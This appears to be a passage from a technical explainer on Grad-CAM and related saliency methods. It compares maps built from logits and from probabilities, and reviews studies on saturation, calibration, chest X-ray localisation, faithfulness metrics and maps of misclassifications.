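Readers seldom see this difference, because the software rescales each map before displaying it. The picture with a cat on the left and a dog on the right shows the effect. Its logits were 8 for cat and 2 for dog, which gives cat 99.75%. Suppose a second picture has the same cat and a more prominent dog, so that channel A2 has the values 4 and 2 on the right instead of 3 and 1. Both logits are then 6, and the model gives each class 50%. These are the Grad-CAM maps for the cat's probability:

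| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture, cat at 99.75% | 0.030 | −0.022 | 0.015 | −0.007 |
| Second picture, cat at 50% | 3 | −3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Either picture, negatives set to zero, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The raw values differ by a factor of about 100, but the finished maps are identical, so a reader can't tell from them which prediction had low confidence.

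### When the pattern changes too

With two classes, the only rival's share is always 1, so the bracket contains no probabilities. For given logit gradients, confidence only scales the map's values. The two probabilities sum to one, so whatever raises the cat's probability lowers the dog's by the same amount. Before the software removes negative values, the dog's map is therefore the cat's map with the signs reversed.

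Something similar happens in larger classifiers when two classes dominate. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* used a VGG-16 trained on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, and chose images where the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. The logit maps for the top two species mostly marked the same areas with different intensity, while the probability maps were almost complementary.

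With three or more classes, the map's pattern depends on how the other classes divide the remaining probability. In the picture of the striped cat, tiger cat has 77% and cat has nearly all the rest, so the map of the tiger cat's probability peaks at the stripes in the bottom left. If dog had the remaining 23% instead, the model would be just as confident in tiger cat, but the map would subtract the dog's gradient. The three channels would have weights of 2.8, −2.9 and 1, and the map would peak at the top left, with the bottom left at 0.68.

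Conversely, confidence can change without altering the pattern. If only the target's logit rises, all the rivals lose probability in the same proportion, so their shares stay the same. The pattern changes only when those shares change or when the logit gradients change, as they usually do from one image to the next.

### What a logit map leaves out

A map of the logit uses only ∇z_c, so it doesn't depend on the other classes or on the model's confidence. This makes the map simpler, but it also means the map can include features that don't affect the prediction.

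Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability, even if the amount varies with the image. Suppose we add 3 to the weight of channel A2 for every class in the cat and dog network. The cat's weights go from 2 and −1 to 2 and 2, and the dog's from −1 and 2 to −1 and 5. Since A2 sums to 4, both logits rise by 12, to 20 and 14. The cat's probability is still 99.75%, and the original and changed networks would give the same probabilities on every other image.

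| Weighted sums for the target cat | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit map, original network | 8 | −3 | 4 | −1 |
| Logit map, 3 added to every A2 weight | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Probability map, either network | 0.030 | −0.022 | 0.015 | −0.007 |

The map now highlights the dog as evidence for the cat. This is correct for the cat's logit, which the dog does raise. But the dog raises the dog's logit by more, so blanking out the top-right cell increases the cat's probability. The map is therefore misleading for anyone who wants to know why the model chose cat.

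Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a real network in this way. In a VGG19 trained on ImageNet, they summed the activations of the top-left unit across all channels of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. This needed no retraining and changed no probability. For a photograph with a soccer ball, the highlighted area in Grad-CAM maps made from the logits moved to the upper left corner. It was also there when the target class was "maze", although the original network's map for that class followed the lines drawn on the grass. The maps made from probabilities did not change.

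Further training would not repair the altered network, because the training loss depends on the probabilities, which the added term doesn't affect. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone could tamper with a model in a public repository without changing its outputs, and that a similar distortion might arise by accident during training. Their examples prove that the distortion is possible, but don't show how large such shared terms are in networks that nobody has tampered with.

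### Why logit maps look sensible anyway

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the same observation and conclude that an individual logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own. They then ask why logit gradients in ordinary networks still look structured and often mark plausible regions.

Rearranging the logarithm of the softmax gives z_c = ln p_c + ln Σ_k e^(z_k). The last term is the same for every class, and training does not constrain it. Srinivas and Fleuret treat e^(z_c) as proportional to how common such an image would be among images of class c. On this reading, the shared term describes how typical the image is overall, every classifier contains an implicit model of what images look like, and the logit gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of class c. Logit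 maps would then look sensible to the extent that the implicit model describes real images accurately.

To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with score matching, an extra training term that brings the implicit model closer to the real distribution of images. They report that a closer match made the gradients more structured and more explanatory, and that a worse match had the opposite effect. The closer match also reduced accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2% in the version they describe. If they are right, a logit map for "husky" may show what makes the photograph a typical picture of a husky, which isn't the same as what made the network prefer "husky" to other breeds.

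By the same argument, a deletion test that records the change in the logit as pixels are deleted measures the implicit model, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead. They do not present the gradient of the loss as a perfect substitute. Two networks can have nearly the same loss but very different loss gradients, because a function's value at a point doesn't determine its slope there.

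The weakness to shared terms depends on softmax. Some networks score each class separately, as the one that gave "bird" 100% and "person" 39% evidently did. If such a network uses a sigmoid to turn each logit into a probability, the gradient of the probability is p_c (1 − p_c) ∇z_c, which doesn't involve the other classes. For a single image, the gradient maps of the logit and the probability are therefore the same after rescaling. Adding a term to every logit would change the probabilities, so it would be detectable.

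### Grad-CAM from every class at once

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, treats a prediction as a game in which the players are the positions in a layer's grid and the score is their joint result. A player's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average amount by which it raises the score when it joins, over all orders of joining. Computing this exactly takes far too long for a large grid, so Cai approximates the score by a straight line through its current value, with the gradient as the slope. Each position's Shapley value is then its activation times its gradient, summed over the channels.

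HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, produces this map. Grad-CAM replaces the gradients within each channel with their average, so its map generally differs from the Shapley value. The two methods agree at the layer just before global average pooling, which reduces each channel to its mean, because all the cells in a channel have the same gradient there.

The game needs a payoff, which can be the logit or the probability. Let E_c be the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class c. A theorem in the same paper states that the map for the probability is

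p_c Σ_k≠c p_k (E_c − E_k)

so it combines the logit maps of all the classes. This follows from the softmax gradient, provided that the method processes gradients linearly. Averaging them is linear, and so is leaving them alone, so the theorem holds for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at any layer. It does not cover methods that drop negative gradients before adding up the channels.

The formula also applies only to maps that still contain their negative values. For tiger cat minus cat in the striped picture, subtracting the full maps gives 0.3 and 0.1 in the right-hand cells. Subtracting the finished maps, where negative values have been set to zero, gives zero in both cells. So a user can't reconstruct a probability map exactly from saved logit maps.

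In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, the same condition was a problem for FullGrad, which is not linear because it takes absolute values. The researchers removed that step, which they say heavily alters the method. The resulting maps were negative everywhere, and showed both positive and negative areas only after a further normalisation.

### Saturation

A function saturates where changes in its input no longer change its output. Nielsen and colleagues list handling saturation as one requirement for an attribution method. A softmax probability always saturates as it approaches 1.

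In an extreme example from Cai, ResNet-18 classified a photograph as an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10^−15. The Grad-CAM map of the probability did not highlight the animal, but the logit map did. In exact arithmetic, rescaling would make the probability map visible however faint it was. But computers commonly store network outputs with about seven significant digits, and at that precision this probability rounds to exactly 1. The factor 1 − p_c then becomes zero, which removes the target class's own gradient from the sum. Depending on how the software computes the sum, the result is either a blank map or a faint map of the rival classes, which rescaling brings to full colour.

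Saturation also makes the straight-line approximation behind the Shapley argument inaccurate. In the first cat and dog picture, the top-left cell has a value of 0.030 in the map of the probability, but its exact Shapley value is about 0.66 when absent cells are set to zero. The map's four values add up to 0.015, whereas the probability rises by 0.498 from an empty picture to the full one. If the payoff is the logit instead, the approximation is exact in this small network, because its logits are weighted sums.

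Integrated gradients deal with saturation by adding up gradients along the whole path from the baseline. For the channels of the same picture, with a baseline of zeros, the path starts at a probability of 0.5, where the factor is 0.25, and ends at 0.9975, where the factor is 0.0025. More than 90% of the rise happens in the first half of the path. The cells receive credits of 0.995, −0.746, 0.498 and −0.249, which add up to the full rise of 0.498. The pattern is the same as in the plain gradient map, but the size reflects the gain in probability instead of the slope at the end of the path.

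However, a long plateau can also spoil the integrated gradients. If the network's output is almost flat over most of the path, its gradients should nearly cancel, but in practice they leave noise. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) concludes that gradients from saturated stretches can dominate the total, and that these gradients are noisier and much less faithful to the model. When the score is a probability, the softmax factor scales this noise. The factor is 0.0099 on a plateau at 0.99 but 0.24 on one at 0.6, so noise from the second plateau counts about 24 times as much. Integrated gradients may thus be cleaner for a very confident prediction than for a less confident one, even if the logits behave in the same way.

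Switching to logits doesn't remove the problem. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) shows a logit that rises quickly on one part of the path and flattens on the rest. The steep part gives better gradients, so the paper proposes concentrating on it. *IG2* (2024) changes the path. In averages over 100 samples from each of three datasets, its path left the saturated area sooner than the path of Guided IG, an earlier method that also avoids that area. A user who keeps the straight path can at least plot the model's output along it, as *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* recommends, to see which parts of the path the credits come from.

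### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct an overconfident or underconfident model. It divides all the logits by the same positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax. Engineers choose T after training, using images set aside for this. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing the predicted class.

Temperature scaling only divides every value in a logit map by the temperature T. Rescaling the map undoes this, so the finished map is the same before and after calibration. The same is true of integrated gradients of the logit.

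For a probability map, the gradient formula gains a factor of 1/T, and its probabilities become the new ones. In the first cat and dog picture, a temperature of 3 lowers the cat's confidence from 99.75% to 88% and makes the raw map about 14 times stronger. The rescaled map doesn't change, because there are only two classes. With more classes, the temperature also changes the rivals' shares. In the striped picture, a temperature of 3 lowers the confidence in tiger cat from 77% to 57% and raises the dog's share of the remainder from 0.2% to 12%:

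| Map of the tiger cat's probability, rescaled | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.06 |
| T = 3 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The stripes remain the strongest evidence, but the rest of the map changes, although the network's weights and its predicted class do not.

At very low temperatures, the map compares the target only with its closest rival, while at very high ones it gives all rivals equal weight. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* tried both comparisons on bird photographs. The maps with equal weights looked almost the same as the logit maps, because each of the many rivals contributed very little. A high enough temperature can therefore remove most of the contrast between classes from a probability map.

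### Choosing a score

The main argument for the logit is that it does not saturate in the softmax, so it still yields a map when the model is nearly certain. It also doesn't depend on which other classes are on the list. If a developer removed the class "cat" from the striped example and left the other weights alone, the tiger cat's logit map would stay the same, but its probability map would move from the stripes to the top-left cell. A reader who wants to know what in the picture resembles a tiger cat may prefer the logit map. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities in general, but they accept that Grad-CAM and other methods prone to vanishing gradients may do better with logits.

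Their case for the probability begins with training, which scores a network on its probabilities, not its logits. For a correctly classified image, the usual training loss is −ln p_c, so the gradient of this one probability is enough to find an input's whole effect on the loss. With logits, we would need the gradient of every class's logit. The probability also gives the same map for any two networks with the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues call this requirement implementation invariance, and define it as equal attributions for functionally equivalent networks. The original and altered VGG19 are functionally equivalent if we count the probabilities as the output, but not if we count the logits. Lerma and Lucas consider the probability the only admissible choice for integrated gradients, whose inventors made this invariance an axiom.

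Experiments confirm that the maps for the two scores highlight different pixels. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* tested nine networks on ImageNet photographs, changing the pixels in the direction given by each gradient map by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the logit's gradient raised the logit, while following the probability's gradient raised the probability and the accuracy.

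They also blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as counting in favour of one bird species. Before blurring, the top species had on average 71% of the two leading species' combined probability, and the runner-up had 29%. When only the runner-up's regions were left sharp, its share rose to 46% if Grad-CAM used the logit and to 76% if it used the probability. Much of what the logit map marked for the runner-up must therefore have counted in favour of the top species too. The measure compares probabilities, so it favours the map based on them.

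The map can also be computed from the logarithm of the probability p_c. The gradient of the logarithm is ∇p_c divided by p_c, so for plain Grad-CAM on a single image it should give the same rescaled map as the probability. In the example that Lerma and Lucas show, the differences were barely visible for Grad-CAM. They were visible for RSI Grad-CAM because it adds up gradients along a path where p_c changes, so dividing by p_c gives more weight to steps with a low probability. The gradient of the logarithm still contains a factor of 1 − p_c, so it also vanishes near certainty.

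Cai proposes a score called ReST, which adds the logit to the logarithm of the probability. The ReST map located the axolotl. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer, the logit map for tiger cat also highlighted the boxer, while the probability and ReST maps highlighted only the cat.

On the ImageNet validation images with ResNet-18, Cai darkened each image outside the highlighted areas and measured the relative fall in the target's probability. The fall averaged 30.2% for the logit, 32.6% for the probability and 18.7% for ReST, where lower is better. When he darkened the highlighted areas instead, the falls were 42.2%, 38.9% and 51.9%, where higher is better. But the ReST maps were about 40% brighter overall than the logit maps. A brighter map keeps more of the image in the first test and removes more of it in the second, so brightness alone may explain part of ReST's better scores. ReST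 can also be distorted in the same way as the logit. For a confident prediction it is almost a pure logit map, so adding 3 to every A2 weight would again highlight the dog as evidence for the cat.

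## Are maps better when the model is more confident?

In one large test on chest X-rays, saliency maps overlapped more with the diseased area when the network gave the disease a higher probability. The correlation across all diseases was weak, and some of it may come from how the researchers scored the maps. Two popular tests of faithfulness, Insertion and Deletion, can't show whether maps are better when the model is more confident, because their scores rise and fall with confidence even if the maps are equally good.

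### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, first posted as a preprint in 2021. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The networks give each finding its own probability because one patient can have several findings. "Confidence" here therefore means the probability of the finding that the map explains, even if another finding on the same X-ray has a higher probability.

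The test set contained 668 X-rays from 500 patients. The researchers made a map for each of ten findings, from an enlarged heart to support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. They compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion (a masking method). An automatic threshold turned each map into an outline.

Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others independently outlined the same findings, which provided a human benchmark. Radiologists often disagree about where a disease ends, so the benchmark shows how much agreement to reasonably expect from a map. All five radiologists knew from the labels which findings were present.

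The main measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. Two outlines of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of one third. The second measure was the hit rate, scored as in the pointing game but with the reference outline instead of a box. For the benchmark, each of the three radiologists marked the most representative point of the finding.

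Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination of method and network, but it still did worse than the radiologists. On average, its IoU was 24% lower than theirs and its hit rate was 29% lower. Its IoU was significantly worse for five of the ten findings and significantly better for two, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). Its hit rate was worse for seven findings and better for none. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower.

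A network can classify a finding very well while its map highlights the wrong place. For support devices, the network's AUROC was 0.969, meaning it ranked a random X-ray with a device above a random X-ray without one about 97% of the time. But the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device in only 36% of cases, and the mean IoU was 0.16. Devices are often long and thin, and Grad-CAM's grid had only 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels wide, which is too coarse to trace a tube.

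### The correlation with confidence

Saporta and colleagues then regressed IoU on the network's probability, once for each finding and once for all findings together. The slope was positive every time. It was steepest for an enlarged mediastinum (the space between the lungs), at 1.97, so a rise of 0.1 in probability went with a rise of about 0.2 in IoU. Because IoU can't exceed 1, a slope this steep can hold over at most about half of the probability scale.

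They also computed rank correlations, which do not assume a straight-line relationship. The highest were 0.73 for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and 0.69 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The pneumothorax figure is based on only 11 cases.

Across all ten findings (2,365 pairs of X-ray and finding), the slope was only 0.109 and the rank correlation 0.285. At that slope, the map for a prediction with a probability of 0.9 has an IoU about 0.04 higher than the map for one with a probability of 0.5. Confidence may therefore be a useful sign of good localisation for some findings, but a given probability does not indicate the same map quality for every finding.

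The researchers suggest that clinicians might use the maps more safely when the model makes a positive prediction with high confidence. There are three reasons to doubt that the correlation supports this suggestion.

A step in the scoring can make maps seem better when the model is more confident. To keep the outlines consistent with the predictions, the researchers erased the outline whenever the probability fell below a cut-off, which they chose for each finding from values between 0 and 0.8. If the finding was present, an erased outline has an IoU of zero. Suppose four X-rays show a disease, the network gives it probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and each map has an IoU of 0.3. The maps are equally good, so the slope of IoU against probability is zero. A cut-off of 0.4 changes the IoUs to 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.3, and the slope becomes 0.52. Any cut-off above zero can create a positive slope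 like this.

The hit rate doesn't have this problem because it uses no cut-off, and every map has a highest point whatever the probability. On X-rays that showed the finding, hits were associated with higher confidence for only four of the ten findings, so the result was not uniform as it was for IoU. The test could have missed weaker relationships, because a hit or a miss carries less information than an IoU.

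The size or shape of the disease could also explain the correlation. A large effusion is easy for the network to detect and easy for a coarse map to cover. If the map's outline takes up 10% of the image and contains the whole diseased area, the IoU is 0.5 for a disease that covers 5% of the image and 0.1 for one that covers 1%. Saporta and colleagues found that IoU rose with size, by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest cases, and fell for elongated or irregular shapes. But each of their regressions had a single explanatory variable, so none compared confident and unconfident predictions for diseases of similar size and shape.

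A low IoU, like the odd map of the octopus, may be due to the network or to the method, and the researchers acknowledge that their results can't show which. The correlation between confidence and IoU is ambiguous in the same way. The network may rely more on the diseased area when it is confident, or Grad-CAM may represent confident predictions more accurately. The researchers also call for work on calibration, since a probability of 0.7 for one disease may correspond to a different accuracy from 0.7 for another.

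### Why Insertion and Deletion follow confidence

The Deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are deleted, so lower is better. The curve starts at the model's confidence on the whole image. If the probability falls in a straight line to zero over the first half of the deletions, the area under it is a triangle equal to a quarter of the starting probability. The score is then 0.22 for a starting confidence of 0.89 and 0.14 for 0.56, so the less confident model scores better even if both maps rank the pixels identically.

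Insertion, where a higher score is better, favours the confident model instead. If the probability rises in a straight line over the first half of the insertions and then stays at its final value, the area under the curve is three quarters of that value. The score is then 0.67 for the model with a confidence of 0.89 and 0.42 for the other.

The two confidences are those of the ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s compared by Nourelahi and colleagues. Their results for five such pairs are below, sorted by mean confidence. Each score is an average over eight saliency methods. Localisation is the percentage of maps from which the researchers could derive a box whose IoU with the human-drawn box was above 0.5.

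| Network | Mean confidence | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Localisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 | 0.135 | 0.780 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.108 | 0.727 | 46.1 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87 | 0.086 | 0.611 | 50.3 |
| AlexNet | 0.79 | 0.074 | 0.582 | 43.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 | 0.073 | 0.632 | 50.9 |
| DenseNet-161, adversarial | 0.66 | 0.054 | 0.579 | 52.1 |
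| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.56 | 0.057 | 0.496 | 53.3 |
| GoogLeNet, adversarial | 0.49 | 0.051 | 0.428 | 52.6 |
| MobileNet-v2, adversarial | 0.41 | 0.034 | 0.338 | 50.7 |
| AlexNet, adversarial | 0.41 | 0.030 | 0.333 | 41.8 |

Ranking the networks by confidence gives almost the same order as ranking them by Deletion score, with only the adversarially trained DenseNet and ResNet out of place. The adversarially trained AlexNet has the best Deletion score but the worst scores for Insertion and localisation. Nourelahi and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the networks' mean confidence and their mean Deletion scores. For individual images, pooled over ten networks and nine methods, the correlation was 0.78. Insertion and Deletion scores were also correlated, at 0.86. Maps that did well on Insertion therefore tended to do badly on Deletion, where a lower score is better.

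In one example, a photograph of a pay phone, the maps from GoogLeNet and its adversarially trained counterpart looked alike, but Deletion gave a better score to the adversarially trained network's map and Insertion gave a better score to GoogLeNet's. For a photograph of a drumstick, both ResNet maps were poor, and Deletion still gave a better score to the map from the less confident network (0.01 against 0.03).

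Dividing each score by the network's mean confidence gives a rough correction. For the ResNet-50 pair, Deletion becomes 0.121 for the ordinary network and 0.102 for the adversarially trained one, so the second network's lead shrinks from 47% to 16%. The corrected Insertion scores are 0.82 and 0.89, which puts the adversarially trained network ahead. The correction divides one average by another, and the two networks' curves may have different shapes, but it suggests that confidence accounts for most of the gap in Deletion and all of the ordinary network's lead in Insertion.

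Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using Deletion or Insertion to compare models whose confidence differs. The same problem arises within one model, where Deletion would tend to give worse scores to the maps of confident predictions and Insertion would tend to give them better ones. Comparing two methods on the same network and image is safer, because both curves start and end at the same probabilities. An average over many images still gives more weight to those the model classifies confidently. If the curves have the same shape, an image whose probability starts at 0.9 counts three times as much as one that starts at 0.3.

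Localisation doesn't depend directly on the probability, and in four of the five pairs in the table, the less confident network localised objects better. This doesn't contradict the chest X-ray result, which compared predictions by the same model. It also doesn't show that low confidence improves maps, because adversarial training changes both a network's confidence and the features it uses. The gain in localisation was significant for gradient methods, but not for Grad-CAM and its relatives or for masking methods.

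Both studies use only convolutional networks, and Nourelahi and colleagues explicitly exclude transformers, the architecture behind many newer image classifiers. No known study from 2025 or 2026 tests how map quality varies with confidence in vision transformers or vision-language models, so these results may not carry over to them.

### Mapping the uncertainty itself

A reader who sees a confidence of 55% may want to know what in the image causes the uncertainty. One approach is to replace the class score with a measure of uncertainty and compute the map in the usual way.

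A common measure is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p_k ln p_k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. In the first cat and dog picture, with cat at 99.75%, the entropy is about 0.02. In the second picture, where each class has 50%, it is 0.69. With two classes, the gradient of the entropy is

−p (1 − p) (z₁ − z₂) (∇z₁ − ∇z₂)

where p is the probability of the first class. In the first picture, this gives a Grad-CAM map that marks the dog, with 1 at the top right and 0.33 at the bottom right after rescaling. That is the right answer, because the dog is the only thing in the picture that counts against "cat".

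In the second picture, the logits are equal, so z₁ − z₂ is zero and the gradient map of the entropy is blank. The map fails when two classes tie because the entropy is then at its maximum, where its slope is zero. Masking still works, and it shows that the uncertainty depends on both animals being present. Covering the top-left cell, where the cat's head might be, makes the model almost certain of "dog", and covering the top-right cell makes it almost certain of "cat".

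Uncertainty can also come from a single object that fits two classes. We can find the cells that support both classes by setting negative values to zero and keeping the smaller of the two classes' values in each cell. For cat and tiger cat in the striped picture, this leaves 7.2 at the top left and 4 at the bottom left, so the map marks the animal that fits both classes. The contrastive map for these classes marks the stripes instead. For cat and dog in the second picture, keeping the smaller values gives an empty map, because no cell supports both classes.

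### Maps of unfamiliar regions

A model can also be unreliable because the image contains something absent from its training data. Softmax confidence may miss this, because it only compares the listed classes. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) therefore uses a competence score, which estimates a lower bound on the probability that the prediction is correct. The score multiplies the estimated probability that the prediction is correct if the image resembles the training data by the estimated probability that it does resemble them. If these are 0.95 and 0.2, the score is 0.19, even if softmax confidence is high.

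They tested five ways to find the regions that lower this score:

- Cropping computes the score for each cell of a grid separately.
- Masking keeps one segment of the image and hides the rest.
- Perturbation changes one segment and checks whether the score rises.
- The gradient method averages the derivative of the score over each segment.
- Reconstruction hides a segment and has a second network fill it in from the classifier's features. A large error suggests that the region is unfamiliar.

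The test images in all three datasets contained things the classifiers had not seen before. They added astronauts and buildings to an empty simulated moon, 20 km/h signs to German speed limit signs of 30 km/h and above, and the surroundings of a park's pavilion to the park's woods and grass. The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of all pixels correctly labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, and the second is the percentage of unfamiliar pixels found.

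| Method | Moon | Speed limit signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 71 / 70 | 22 / 54 | 38 / 48 |
| Masking | 84 / 33 | 48 / 20 | 35 / 29 |
| Perturbation | 84 / 30 | 84 / 32 | 38 / 22 |
| Gradients | 82 / 51 | 84 / 61 | 77 / 81 |
| Reconstruction | 96 / 89 | 92 / 58 | 76 / 79 |

Reconstruction did very well on the moon, but it scored 92% on the road signs, where a map that marked nothing would have scored about 97%. The reported rates imply that the unfamiliar part, the digit 2, covered only about 3% of the pixels. Of the pixels that reconstruction marked as unfamiliar, only 26% belonged to the digit. The gradient method often gave more weight to the familiar 0 than to the 2. Pohland and Tomlin point out that a 2 looks much like the 3 in the training signs, so parts of the background may have been less familiar to the network than the new digit.

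On the moon images, ten ordinary class-map methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, found between 18% and 39% of the unfamiliar pixels, while reconstruction found 89%. These methods were not designed to find unfamiliar objects, so the result doesn't count against them as explanations of a class. But someone who uses a Grad-CAM map to find out why a model is unreliable may be looking in the wrong place.

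The two best methods also measure different things. The gradient method shows which regions the competence score depends on. Reconstruction doesn't use the score, so it can mark an unfamiliar rock that has no effect on the prediction. Pohland and Tomlin tested only images with clearly unfamiliar regions and left images like those in the training data to later work. Their results therefore provide little evidence about cases where a model is unsure between two diseases that were common in its training data.

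## What does the map show when the prediction is wrong?

By default, the software computes the map for the class with the highest score, so when a classifier makes a mistake, the map shows the evidence for the wrong class. A map for the true class could show whether the model had responded to the right object, but only someone who knows the true class can request it. Researchers with labelled test images can compare the two maps, but a doctor with a new X-ray can't, and nothing marks the default map as explaining a wrong prediction.

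Drawing maps for several of the top classes partly addresses this. The VGG-16 that Selvaraju and colleagues used has the wrong top prediction for 30.38% of ImageNet's validation images, and the true class is missing from its top five for 10.89%. A set of five maps would therefore include one for the true class in about 64% of the model's errors. The reader still wouldn't know which of the five it was, or that the top prediction was wrong.

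### Four patterns

Whether the picture with a cat on the left and a dog on the right counts as an error depends on its label. If the classes are cat, tiger cat and dog, and there is no channel for stripes, the model predicts cat with a confidence of 69%. These are the finished Grad-CAM maps:

| Target class | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (predicted) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
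| Tiger cat | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The model is right if the label is "cat" and wrong if it is "dog" or "tiger cat". The maps for the predicted and true classes mark different objects when the label is "dog", but the same object when it is "tiger cat". The default map is the first row in all three cases.

Maps that mark different objects suggest that the model found evidence for both classes and more of it for the wrong one. Covering the left-hand side confirms this here, because the cat's logit falls from 8 to −4 and the dog's rises from 2 to 8. But the maps would look the same whether the thing on the left is a cat or a cushion that activates the cat channel. If it is a cat, the fault lies partly with a dataset that allows only one label per picture, whereas if it is a cushion, the model has misrecognised it.

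When the maps for the predicted and labeled classes mark the same object, the model has probably found the object and confused two classes that share features. The maps don't show which detail was decisive. A distinguishing feature, such as stripes, may be hidden, the network may never have learned to use it, or the label may be wrong. If the method ignores the target class, as guided backpropagation does, the two maps will match for almost any error, so the match means little until the reader has ruled this out.

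A map can also highlight the background. Suppose the dog sits alone on the right, in front of a sofa. A sofa channel has a weight of 2 for cat and 0 for dog because many cats in the training photographs lay on sofas. If this channel has a value of 5 at the bottom left and 2 at the bottom right, the logits are 10 for cat and 8 for dog, so the model predicts cat. The cat map peaks on the sofa at the bottom left, while the dog map still peaks on the dog. The cat map correctly shows the cause of the error, since without the sofa the logits would be −4 for cat and 8 for dog. It doesn't show how many other predictions depend on sofas, or how many cats the model gets right because of them.

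Sometimes the map highlights no clear region. Suppose each of the four cells lowers the cat's logit by 0.25 and the dog's by 0.75. The logits are then −1 and −3, so the model predicts cat with 88% confidence, but the cat map is blank because nothing in the picture raises the cat's logit. A blank or diffuse map can also result from saturation, an unsuitable layer, or evidence, such as texture, that covers the whole picture. Rescaling can make a nearly uniform map look as if it has a definite peak. For example, cells with the values 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 2.0 become 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

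### Reasonable explanations for wrong answers

Selvaraju and colleagues examined errors of VGG-16 by comparing the maps for the predicted and the correct class, which they made by multiplying Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. In two of their four examples, the correct class was not among the network's top five predictions. They attribute some errors to ambiguities in ImageNet's labels, and conclude that predictions which seem unreasonable can have reasonable explanations. In another example, a scene-recognition network labelled a picture without any rope as a rope bridge, and the channels that mattered most responded to water and bridges.

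They give no count of how many errors have a reasonable explanation, so the examples show only that some do. A reasonable map helps a researcher who knows that the prediction is wrong to understand the mistake, but it may lead someone unaware of the error to believe the prediction is right.

When a prediction is wrong, the map can suggest a cause, which retraining can then test. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using photographs from an image search engine. The network reached 82% accuracy on a gender-balanced test set, but it often mistook female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added photographs of male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained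 network reached 90% accuracy. The same sign of trouble had also appeared in a photograph that the first network classified correctly, where the map again highlighted the face.

### How people rated maps of errors

Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, asked people to judge pairs of saliency maps, one for the true class and one for the predicted class. They trained a VGG-16 on photographs of 20 kinds of animal, which it classified with 96.6% accuracy. Participants saw misclassified photographs with both maps and rated how far they agreed that the maps justified the mistake, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each survey had 24 questions and about 20 to 25 respondents, who knew some machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods.

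The mean ratings for the nine methods ranged from 3.11 for integrated gradients to 3.38 for Gradient SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. FullGrad scored 3.36, the plain input gradient 3.26 and Grad-CAM 3.22. All nine means are just above "neither agree nor disagree". The gap between the best and worst methods is no more than a quarter of the standard deviation of any single method's ratings, and Samuel and colleagues report no significance test. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that any method explains errors better than another.

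A separate experiment in the same paper casts doubt on what the ratings measure. Participants saw the maps for a photograph's top four classes and had to pick the one for the true class. They succeeded 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, the best method, and 23.7% with FullGrad, compared with 25% for guessing. People rated FullGrad's maps among the best justifications for errors, even though they couldn't tell which of its maps was for the true class. A map can look like a good justification without reflecting what the network used, although Samuel and colleagues treat a justifiable explanation of an error as a sign of a reliable method. Their participants also knew the prediction was wrong, which users of a classifier usually don't.

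### Adversarial images

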